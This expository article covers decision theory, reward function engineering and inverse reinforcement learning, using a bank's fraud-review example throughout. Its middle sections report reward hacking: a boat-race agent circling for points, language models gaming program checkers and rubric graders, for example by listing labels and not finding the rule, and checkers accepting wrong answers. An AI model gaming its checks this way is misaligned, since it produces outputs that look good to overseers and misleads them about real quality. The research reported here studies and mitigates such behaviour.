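# Learning human judgment from decision data and automating the evaluation of payoffs

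## Prediction, judgment and payoffs

A decision under uncertainty depends on how likely each possible state of the world is and how good or bad each available action would be in each state. Some economists who study artificial intelligence call estimating the likelihoods prediction and determining the payoffs judgment. In the late 2010s, three of them at the University of Toronto built a theory of AI on the premise that machines would supply cheap prediction and people would continue to supply judgment. Computer scientists were by then already working on ways for machines to supply judgment too. How far that can go depends on what judgment is and why anyone thought it had to come from people.

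### The decision problem

Statistical decision theory, the standard mathematics of choice under uncertainty, starts with someone who picks an action x from a set of possible actions. The result also depends on a state θ, which the decision maker cannot observe when choosing. A payoff function u(x, θ) gives the value of taking action x when the state turns out to be θ. If a signal s arrives before the choice (a test result, say, or the output of a fraud detector), the decision maker revises the probabilities of the states and then chooses x to

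maximise E[ u(x, θ) | s ],

which is the average of u(x, θ) over the states, with each state weighted by its probability given s. With a handful of states this is simple arithmetic. Multiply the payoff in each state by the probability of that state, add up, and compare the actions.

A better predictor changes the probabilities but not u. The theory normally takes u as known. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, observed that almost all economists, computer scientists and decision scientists make this assumption, and called it highly unrealistic. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), the paper he was discussing, drops it. In their model, somebody has to discover u for each combination of action and state, which takes time and effort. They call this process judgment, a much narrower meaning than the word has in ordinary speech.

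Their example from radiology shows the division. A machine that reads a scan might predict a 66.6% chance that a mass in a patient's liver is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. A physician who is considering a biopsy also needs to know the payoffs of a biopsy and of doing nothing in each of the three cases, and those six values are not in the scan.

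Prediction without judgment can be worth nothing in this model. Suppose there are two equally likely states. A safe action pays 5 in both. A risky action pays either 10 or −5 in each state, and before applying judgment the decision maker considers the two values equally likely. The risky action is then worth 2.5 on average, so the decision maker chooses the safe one. A perfect forecast of the state doesn't change that choice, because the decision maker still does not know whether the risky action pays 10 or −5 in the forecast state. Free judgment with no forecast would raise the average payoff from 5 to 6.25, because the risky action sometimes pays 10 in both states. Judgment and forecast together would raise it to 7.5.

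In Agrawal and colleagues' model, judgment takes time. Each period of thought gives the decision maker only some chance of working out the payoff, and each period of delay shrinks what they eventually get. If each period reduces the value by a tenth, then in the example above, once the forecast is known, thinking is better than taking the safe 5 only when the chance of success per period is greater than one in six. For harder questions, it is rational to stay with the default without thinking.

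### A bank and a card payment

Card fraud is the standard illustration, and computer scientists were using it well before the economists. A bank sees a payment and must approve or refuse it. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank b. Approving a fraudulent one loses c. Refusing earns 0 in either case. If p is the probability of fraud, approving is worth (1 − p)b − pc on average, so the bank should refuse whenever

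p > b / (b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 49, the cutoff is 1/50, or 2%. A payment with a 1% chance of fraud is worth 0.99 − 0.49 = 0.50 to the bank, which should approve it. A payment with a 5% chance is worth 0.95 − 2.45 = −1.50, so the bank should refuse it, even though 19 out of 20 such customers are honest. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this rule for any choice with two actions and two states. He showed that the decision depends on the payoffs only through a single number, which for the bank is the ratio of c to b, so doubling both leaves the cutoff at 2%.

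The fraud detector supplies p. A better detector pushes p towards 0 or 1 for more payments, but it does not supply b or c. A bank that believed c was 9 when it was 49 would set its cutoff at 10% and lose money on every group of payments with a fraud probability between 2% and 10%, however accurate its detector. The sizes of b and c would stop mattering only if the bank were completely certain about each payment, and even then it would have to know that it prefers honest payments to fraudulent ones.

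*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example from the developers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, applies hand-written payoffs to 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The payoffs are as follows: approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its amount, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, refusing a legitimate one costs €5, and refusing a fraudulent one gains €50. On the half of the data held back for testing, approving everything earned about €221,400. A statistical model that refused any payment more likely than not to be fraudulent earned €244,920. The same kind of model earned €249,433 with a cutoff of 0.03, which did best under these payoffs. Prediction therefore added about €23,500, and taking the payoffs into account added roughly €4,500 more without improving prediction. The second gain is a rough estimate because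 the test half contains only about 246 frauds, and the developers warn that such estimates can be unreliable.

The €5 and the €50 are guesses, and such guesses can change the cutoff a great deal. Elkan's version of the example has the same 2% gain and the same loss of the full amount, which on their own put the cutoff just under 2% for a payment of any size. But Elkan also counted a $20 loss for refusing a legitimate payment, because it annoys the customer, and a $20 gain for refusing a fraudulent one, because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. With the same detector, these figures raise the cutoff to about 15% for a $100 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 payment.

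Better figures are hard to obtain. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* explains that a missed fraud costs the bank the payment, exposes it to further misuse of the card and damages its reputation, while a wrong refusal inconveniences a customer, sets off a useless investigation and also damages the bank's reputation. Prat gave university admissions as a second case. A university can train a model on past students to predict an applicant's grades, but the university does not learn from this what admitting people with high grades is worth to it in the long run, which depends on what sort of graduates they become and what they add to its standing and finances. Prat concluded that analyzing big data cannot solve the problem of judgment.

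That seems too strong, because part of any payoff is a matter of fact. A bank with good records can estimate how many customers leave after a wrongful refusal and how much they would have spent. Computer scientists were working on this kind of estimate early on. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, pointed to methods for cases in which costs and probabilities are both unknown and a model has to estimate both. Such records don't show how much the bank ought to care about a customer's embarrassment at the till, beyond the lost business. That still has to be decided, and the economists assumed that a person would decide it.

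### The assumption that only people judge

In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that, beyond some rudimentary experiments in closed environments, there was "no current way for an AI to impute a utility function" that resides in humans. (A utility function is a payoff function that represents someone's preferences.) For this reason, they said in a footnote that they assume only humans can do judgment, so far as their results bear on what humans are comparatively good at. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had made the same assumption in a 2018 working paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, where they described judgment as uniquely human "at the moment".

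As a description of research, the economists' claim was already out of date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell first posed the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour in 1998, according to an entry on the forum LessWrong. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2000, offered three procedures for extracting a payoff function from observed behaviour. Four years later, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addressed tasks such as driving, which an expert can demonstrate but would struggle to specify as an exact trade-off between speed, safety and comfort. The claim holds up better as a description of what a firm could use in 2018, because these early methods needed strong assumptions, such as that the observed behaviour was optimal or that the payoff was a weighted sum of features the researchers already knew.

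The same economists also recognized that the boundary between prediction and judgment would shift. In their 2018 conclusion, Agrawal and colleagues noted that they had defined judgment as an intervention that nobody can describe, since anything describable could become part of what a machine predicts. They conceded that this definition is useful only in a static setting. When a person overrules the machine because of a cost it has missed, the intervention becomes data. Given enough interventions, the machine can infer when such costs arise, and prediction can then replace judgment.

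Suppose the bank's fraud detector gives a payment a 4% chance of fraud, above the cutoff, but a human reviewer approves it because the payer has banked there for twenty years and would be insulted by a refusal. After several thousand such cases, a model fitted to the bank's records may be able to predict the reviewer's decision from the length of the relationship and the size of the payment. The reviewer's sense of what a long-standing customer is worth has then become a prediction problem, because a machine can estimate it from available information.

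Prediction means working out what is the case, and judgment means working out what it would be worth. In principle a person or a machine could do either, so the boundary between human and machine work can move. Its position at a given time depends partly on how much usable data exists about what people value. The 2018 paper named rare events, privacy and unwilling human trainers as limits on that data. The boundary also depends on how much of their judgment people can state explicitly. Agrawal and colleagues accepted in 2019 that programmers can encode judgment in a machine. They explained self-driving vehicles that way, because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation once the car can tell which situation it is in. Being able to encode judgment doesn't mean a firm will profit from doing so.

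Some of the disagreement is about what "judgment" means. The more useful definition is working out u, because a machine that works out u is then judging, and one can ask how well it does so. If judgment instead means whatever nobody can describe, no machine will ever exercise it, because each success gets reclassified as prediction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since adopted a broader sense. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, judgment includes the ability to spot opportunities to start or improve a process, and tools that enhance mental abilities may or may not complement it, depending on the type of judgment.

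### How payoffs get into a machine

There are three main ways to obtain payoffs. People can write them down, as the scikit-learn developers did with their €5 and €50. A machine can infer them from people's choices, such as the reviewer's approvals and refusals. Or people can rate or compare outcomes, and a machine can fit a payoff function to the ratings or comparisons. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr say that a version of the ratings method changes the expert's role from demonstrator to judge, so the behaviour under review no longer has to be good.

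In computer science, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly by giving probabilities to several actions; "refuse above 2%" is a policy. A reward is a payoff, the number that the machine's designers want its actions to maximize. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, usually in small steps over many examples, so that its outputs fit the examples better or earn more reward.

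### Copying choices and learning payoffs

A bank with a file of its reviewer's past decisions on payments can use it in two ways. In behavioural cloning, it fits a policy directly to the decisions, so that the machine treats each payment as the reviewer treated similar ones. In inverse reinforcement learning, it looks for a reward that would make the reviewer's decisions sensible, and the machine derives its own policy from that reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two in roughly these terms. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes inverse reinforcement learning as a shift from replicating behaviour to understanding the motivation behind it.

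The two machines may approve and refuse exactly the same payments until circumstances change. Suppose the reviewer always refused online purchases from abroad because 5% of them were fraudulent, and then a new security check lowers the rate to 1%. A clone fitted to the old decisions keeps refusing them. A machine that has learned the reviewer's payoffs, and receives the new fraud rate from the detector, compares 1% with the 2% cutoff and approves them. Ng and Russell had this sort of case in mind when they called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

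Unlike cloning, inferring payoffs from choices requires an assumption about how the two are related, for example that the reviewer always picks the best option. According to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour leaves a set of reward functions that explain it equally well but can recommend different actions in a new environment. A machine that learns the wrong one may perform badly there.

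Copying can also fail when nothing in the world has changed, because there are many good answers. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, studied a learner that sees one correct answer to each of many questions and must then answer new ones. A mathematics problem may have millions of valid solutions that differ in approach, wording or punctuation. The usual way to train a language model on expert answers is to make those answers as probable as possible, which amounts to learning which valid solutions the expert tends to write. Joshi and colleagues assumed only that the rule for what counts as a good answer is one of a finite list of candidate rules, and nothing about the expert's habits. They proved that the usual method can then fail to learn, while a method built on the candidate rules comes close to the expert's success rate. The number of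 examples this method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so squaring the number of rules only doubles the examples needed. It does not depend on how many correct answers there are.

The usual method does well when the expert's habits are simple enough to model. So the result favours learning payoffs where it is easier to say what makes an answer good than to describe how a particular person produces one, as with a mathematical proof or a piece of software. This is mostly not true of the bank's reviewer, who has two possible answers to every payment. The case for learning payoffs there depends on what happens when the pattern of fraud changes.

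## Writing payoffs down: reward function engineering

When the scikit-learn developers put a price of €5 on a wrongful refusal, they were doing what the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) call reward function engineering. *AI leads to reward function engineering* defines this as determining "the rewards to various actions, given the predictions made by the AI". The economists granted that a machine could use customer data to maximize a bank's profit, but someone would still have to specify which measure of profit to use. They expected this work to become more valuable as prediction got cheaper.

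### What the work consists of

Somebody has to choose which outcomes count, weight them, set penalties for the bad ones and test what behaviour results. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that a self-driving car's payoff function should cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Leaving one out amounts to valuing it at zero. The right weights also depend on whose interests count, since passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians may want different ones.

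Designers can easily set a penalty far too low. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points in a crash, while a parked car earns nothing. Even though the penalty is 100 times the reward for a kilometre, driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the car covers more than 100 kilometres between crashes, so a car that crashes every 101 kilometres still outscores a parked one.

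Knox and colleagues ran this kind of test on nine reward functions from published research on self-driving. Seven gave a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The other two got that order right, but none of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety is beside the point.)

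One argument for low penalties is that a car that is still learning crashes constantly, and if crashes are penalized heavily it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues proposed starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that nobody mistakes the small penalty, which is a training aid, for the actual payoff.

All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error, adjusting the payoffs until the trained car drove acceptably. This tests the resulting behaviour with only one learning algorithm and in one set of conditions, and the payoffs may fail elsewhere. It is safer to check the payoffs before any training, by seeing whether the reward function ranks pairs of outcomes the same way people do when they agree on the ranking. Knox and colleagues also repeated the textbook advice to reward outcomes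 and leave the method open, which at least 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed did not follow. One penalized changing lanes, for example, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### Before or after the prediction

A self-driving car acts as soon as it has a prediction, so people have to set its payoffs beforehand. The same is true for a bank that approves card payments in a fraction of a second. But in other work there may be too many possible predictions for anyone to value every outcome in advance. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb noted that a person then waits for the prediction before assessing the payoffs, which is how people already make most decisions.

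The two approaches differ mainly in how much work they take. If a scan could show any of 1,000 conditions and a doctor has three possible responses, writing down every payoff in advance means setting 3,000 values, most of which nobody will ever use. A doctor who waits for the scan needs values only for the few conditions that it makes likely. But the doctor has to do this again for every patient, while the bank writes its payoffs once and applies them to millions of payments.

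### The boat race

Payoffs written in advance can go wrong in ways that nobody notices until a machine acts on them. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, a video game called CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error to earn more reward.

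The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The score was a poor proxy because it matched the real aim only for players who were trying to finish. People already know that they are supposed to race in a racing game, so the designers did not need to build this into the points, but the agent had only the points. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that is meant to make the real goal easier to learn, and said that it had changed which policy was best. OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing,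 so the targets may have been the whole objective.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb used the boat race to argue that people would keep a central role in judgment as long as the goal given to a machine differs from the organization's true, hard-to-measure objective. The race also shows that people can exercise that judgment badly. Clark and Amodei suggested, among other things, learning from human demonstrations and from human feedback, both of which reduce how much of the payoff people have to write down.

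### How a better score can mean a worse result

A proxy reward stands in for the true payoff and is easier to write or measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true payoff is too complex to codify exactly, so that in practice a machine always works towards a proxy. This is often harmless, but it does harm when the machine can increase the proxy reward through actions that lower the true payoff.

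The bank gains 1 on each honest payment it approves and loses 49 on each fraudulent one. If it tells its system only to stop as many frauds as possible, the system refuses the riskiest payments first, then progressively less risky ones.

| Payments refused | Frauds stopped (the proxy) | Profit compared with refusing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a 50% chance of fraud | 50 | +2,400 |
| also 100 with a 10% chance | 60 | +2,800 |
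| also 10,000 with a 1% chance | 160 | −2,200 |

The last step stops 100 more frauds, which saves 4,900, but it also turns away 9,900 honest payments, which costs 9,900. The proxy leaves out honest customers, so it gives the system no incentive to stop at the second row.

If the bank had tested the system while its staff could handle only 200 refusals a day, it would have seen the number of frauds stopped rise along with profit, and might have concluded that the first was a good measure of the second. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same sequence in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but superficial features that merely tend to accompany quality later dominate the score. Computer scientists call this reward hacking, which they usually define as raising an imperfect proxy in a way that lowers the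 true payoff. Knox and colleagues considered the term unfair because it implies that the machine is at fault for correctly optimizing a flawed function.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a machine should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross lawns and dirt paths to reach a target. She penalizes grass but doesn't mention lava, because she doesn't expect any. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

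The method rests on one assumption: designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. The true reward is a list of weights w on features of a route, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. For each reward w̃ that Alice might have written, the robot works out which routes it would take in her environment and records their average features, φ̃. The true value of those routes is w·φ̃, each feature multiplied by its true weight and added up. The probability that Alice would write w̃ if her true reward were w is then

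P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she might have written, and β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around. The probability of each candidate w, given what Alice wrote, is proportional to P(w̃ | w) times the probability the robot gave w beforehand.

Suppose Alice's map has a path of 10 dirt cells and a short cut across 6 cells of grass. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1. The true reward for each grass cell is either −2 or −1, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. Alice could write either value for grass, and she writes −2, which sends the robot along the path. If the true reward is −2, the path is worth −10 and the short cut −12, so with β = 1 she would write this value 88% of the time. If the true reward is −1, the short cut is worth −6, and she would write −2 only 2% of the time.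 The robot therefore becomes 98% sure that the true reward for grass is −2.

Now suppose that the true penalty for a lava cell is either 1 or 100, again with equal probability. Neither route crosses lava, so the penalty doesn't affect the value of either, and Alice would have been just as likely to write her reward in both cases. The robot's probability therefore stays at 50%, whatever lava penalty her code contains, even though her reward is strong evidence about grass.

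Averaging over the candidate reward functions would discard the robot's uncertainty about them, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample several candidates and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. They tested the method in a simulated grid, with design maps of dirt and grass and test maps that were 5% lava. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even without a lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, and the others because they had to make inferences from the labels instead of the raw observations.

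This is a proof of concept, and no human designers took part. Exact inference requires planning under every reward the designer might have written, which is impossible in all but tiny problems, so the researchers used approximations. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. They thought asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to progress. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, applied the same reasoning to a practical difficulty. Finding one reward that works in every environment takes many rounds of tuning, so their designers wrote a separate reward for each environment, and the method inferred a common one from the set.

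A bank could use the idea without the formal method. If it wrote "stop fraud" with only high-risk payments in mind, the instruction is poor evidence about what to do with a payment that has a 1% chance of fraud, so the system should ask the bank.

### Rewards that a program checks

Developers of language models now write payoffs on a large scale. The simplest form is the verifiable reward. A program called a checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such rewards and of the mistakes checkers make. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to each question, the checker scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. This is cheap because nobody has to rate individual answers.

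The checker is still a proxy. Some checkers reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and in one audit four versions of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of correct rewordings of the reference answer. Tests of code have the opposite problem. They can accept wrong programs, because passing them is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a standard programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Proof checkers are much stricter, but they verify only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

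Gupta and Joshi concluded that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed at 30%. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a loophole is rewarded every time the model uses it, so training teaches the model to exploit it.

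Loopholes also arise unintentionally. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that required finding a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether each example got the right label. Models trained on verifiable rewards often skipped the rule and listed the labels one by one, which passed. Models without that training did not do this. As Knox and colleagues do for driving, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a software checker on many generated answers before training starts, to find the wrong ones that it accepts.

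### Rubrics scored by a model

Most questions have no answer key. For these, developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a second language model marks each answer against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every question its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. In one version, an essential criterion counted 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. The reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, an answer that met all but the important one would score 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion. An older, related method uses a constitution, a set of general principles that a model applies to every question to generate preference labels.

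Language models drafted the rubrics from reference answers, and the version that did best overall replaced fixed weights with the judging model's own weighting of the criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, models trained on machine-written rubrics scored 35.9% and models trained on human-written ones scored 34.8%. The score fell to 32.0% when the machine-written rubrics were drafted without reference answers. Models trained on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, with no rubric, scored 23.9%. Language models could therefore do most of the rubric writing, provided that someone supplied good reference answers.

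These scores call for some caution because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers in both training and the main evaluation. Some of the improvement could have come from answers that suited that judge. A smaller gain on a multiple-choice science test, where a judge's biases hardly matter, suggests that some of the improvement was real.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with rubrics. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies marked the answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. These marks were not used in training. The researchers then counted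 how many of the criteria that the grader had only just begun to credit were rejected by all three outside judges.

With the weak grader, the wrongly credited share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, while the training reward kept climbing. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims the answer never made, or accepted something on roughly the right topic.

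The rubric remained flawed even with a better grader. After medical training with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. But without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

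This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. The rubrics resemble the bank's instruction to stop fraud, which rewards one kind of success and gives little weight to the harm done in achieving it. However, Mahmoud and colleagues showed only that the uneven weighting and the problem occurred together. They did not train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

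Several features of the design weaken the comparison without the rubric. The judges were models, although on a separate set of answers their marks agreed with those of medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Although they had no rubric, their instructions told them to count false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one, which may explain part of their preference for the original model. Each configuration also had only one training run. The evidence that wrong credit grew under the weak grader is stronger, since the growth appeared in both subjects and again, in medicine, with models two and four times as large.

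Researchers are testing several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the training target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and fixes them before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to show when a model starts to exploit one, and tests an agent that searches training logs for that moment.

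## Inferring payoffs from observed decisions: inverse reinforcement learning

A bank whose managers cannot estimate the cost of a missed fraud may be able to infer it from its staff's past decisions, if the staff weighed fraud against lost business roughly consistently. Computer scientists developed inverse reinforcement learning for such problems, but economists had used much the same approach under another name since the 1980s.

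### From a cutoff to a cost

The bank's rule is to refuse a payment whenever the probability of fraud p is above b/(b + c), so we can calculate c/b from the threshold its staff use. If they refuse everything above 2% and approve everything below it, then b/(b + c) = 0.02, so c/b = 0.98/0.02 = 49. The staff behave as if approving a fraud were 49 times as bad as approving an honest payment is good, even if none of them has ever thought of that number.

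Real staff are less tidy. A reviewer may approve a payment with a 2.5% chance of fraud on Monday and refuse a similar one on Friday. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that people choose with some noise, and that they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(approve) = σ(β[(1 − p)b − pc]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The expression in square brackets is the average payoff of approving, and refusing pays 0. When the two are equally good, the reviewer approves half the time. The number β measures consistency. At β = 0 the reviewer is tossing a coin, and a very large β brings back the sharp cutoff.

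The analyst then looks for the payoffs that make the recorded decisions most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Because the average payoff of approving equals b − (b + c)p, this is an ordinary logistic regression of the decisions on p, with intercept βb and slope −β(b + c).

Suppose the staff approved 88% of payments with a 1% chance of fraud and 12% of payments with a 3% chance. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12,

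β(0.99b − 0.01c) = 2 and β(0.97b − 0.03c) = −2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives β(b + c) = 200, and substituting back gives βb = 4. So (b + c)/b = 50 and c/b = 49, as before. If less consistent staff had approved 62% and 38%, the same steps would give β(b + c) = 50 and βb = 1, and c/b would still be 49. The extra noise makes the approval rate change more gradually around the cutoff, which stays in the same place.

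The analyst cannot estimate b, c and β separately from the log, because multiplying both payoffs by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged. The analyst therefore learns the payoffs only up to scale, and knowing one of them in euros fixes the scale. If the bank's accounts show that it earns €2 on a €100 payment, a ratio of 49 means that it loses €98 on a fraud.

The same regression can estimate payoffs that nobody has written down. With b = 1 and c = 49, approving a payment with a 4% chance of fraud is worth 0.96 − 1.96 = −1. A reviewer who still approves such payments for customers of twenty years must think that refusing them has a payoff of −1 or lower. If the analyst adds the length of the relationship to the regression, its coefficient estimates how much each year counts. These inferences assume that the staff believed the fraud probabilities in the log.

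### Decisions with consequences later on

So far we have treated each payment separately. But a refusal today may lose a customer's business for the next ten years, and in such cases the analyst has to work out what consequences the staff expected from each choice. The standard description of these problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the decision maker can see), the actions available in each state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

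The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, assuming the best choices from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. Recovering r from observed actions is much harder than the bank's regression, because the analyst must work out how somebody with each candidate reward would plan in order to test it.

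In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started with the simplest case, in which the reward depends only on the state and the observed person always acts optimally. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives their condition. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the person does next, so it cancels out of the comparison. The observed action a* is therefore optimal if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would:

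Σ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a,

where V(s′) is the value of being in state s′ and continuing to act as the person does. Suppose there are two rooms, and someone always goes to room A and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B): room A is at least as rewarding as room B.

Many rewards make the observed behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Requiring the observed behaviour to do at least as well as each alternative gives a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, so linear programming, a standard method, can find that reward quickly.

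### Matching what the expert achieves

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave a way to do as well as an expert without finding the expert's true reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s) of known features φ of the state s, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something. For a given way of driving, it adds up the features along each journey, discounting later ones, and averages over journeys to get a list of feature counts μ. The total payoff of that way of driving is then w·μ.

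If a learner spends as much time in each lane as the expert and collides as often, both get the same payoff under any weights on lanes and collisions. More generally, if each of the learner's counts is within ε of the expert's, its payoff is within ε of the expert's payoff, provided that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin of more than ε. A person can then pick an acceptable policy from the collection, or the program can mix several at random so that their average counts match the expert's.

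Abbeel and Ng compared this with copying in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrated journeys. A program that repeated the expert's action in each cell, and acted at random in cells where it had not seen the expert, needed far more journeys. This is expected, since the copying program had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells, while their method needed at most 64 weights. The comparison favors the learned reward, though, because the expert was in fact maximizing a weighted sum of the features and the learner could compute the best policy for any weights exactly.

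In a second test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was to avoid collisions, and another was to hit as many cars as possible. The method learned a collision weight of −0.08 from the careful style and +0.23 from the destructive one. The destructive demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned driver about 13%, so the method reproduces the demonstrator's priorities whether or not they are desirable.

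### Allowing for noisy experts

Looking for the widest margin works badly when the expert is inconsistent, because there may be no reward under which the expert's behaviour is clearly better than every alternative. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir instead gave each candidate reward a prior probability and updated it with each observed action, assuming that people take action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). With two actions and no later consequences, this is the formula for the bank's reviewer.

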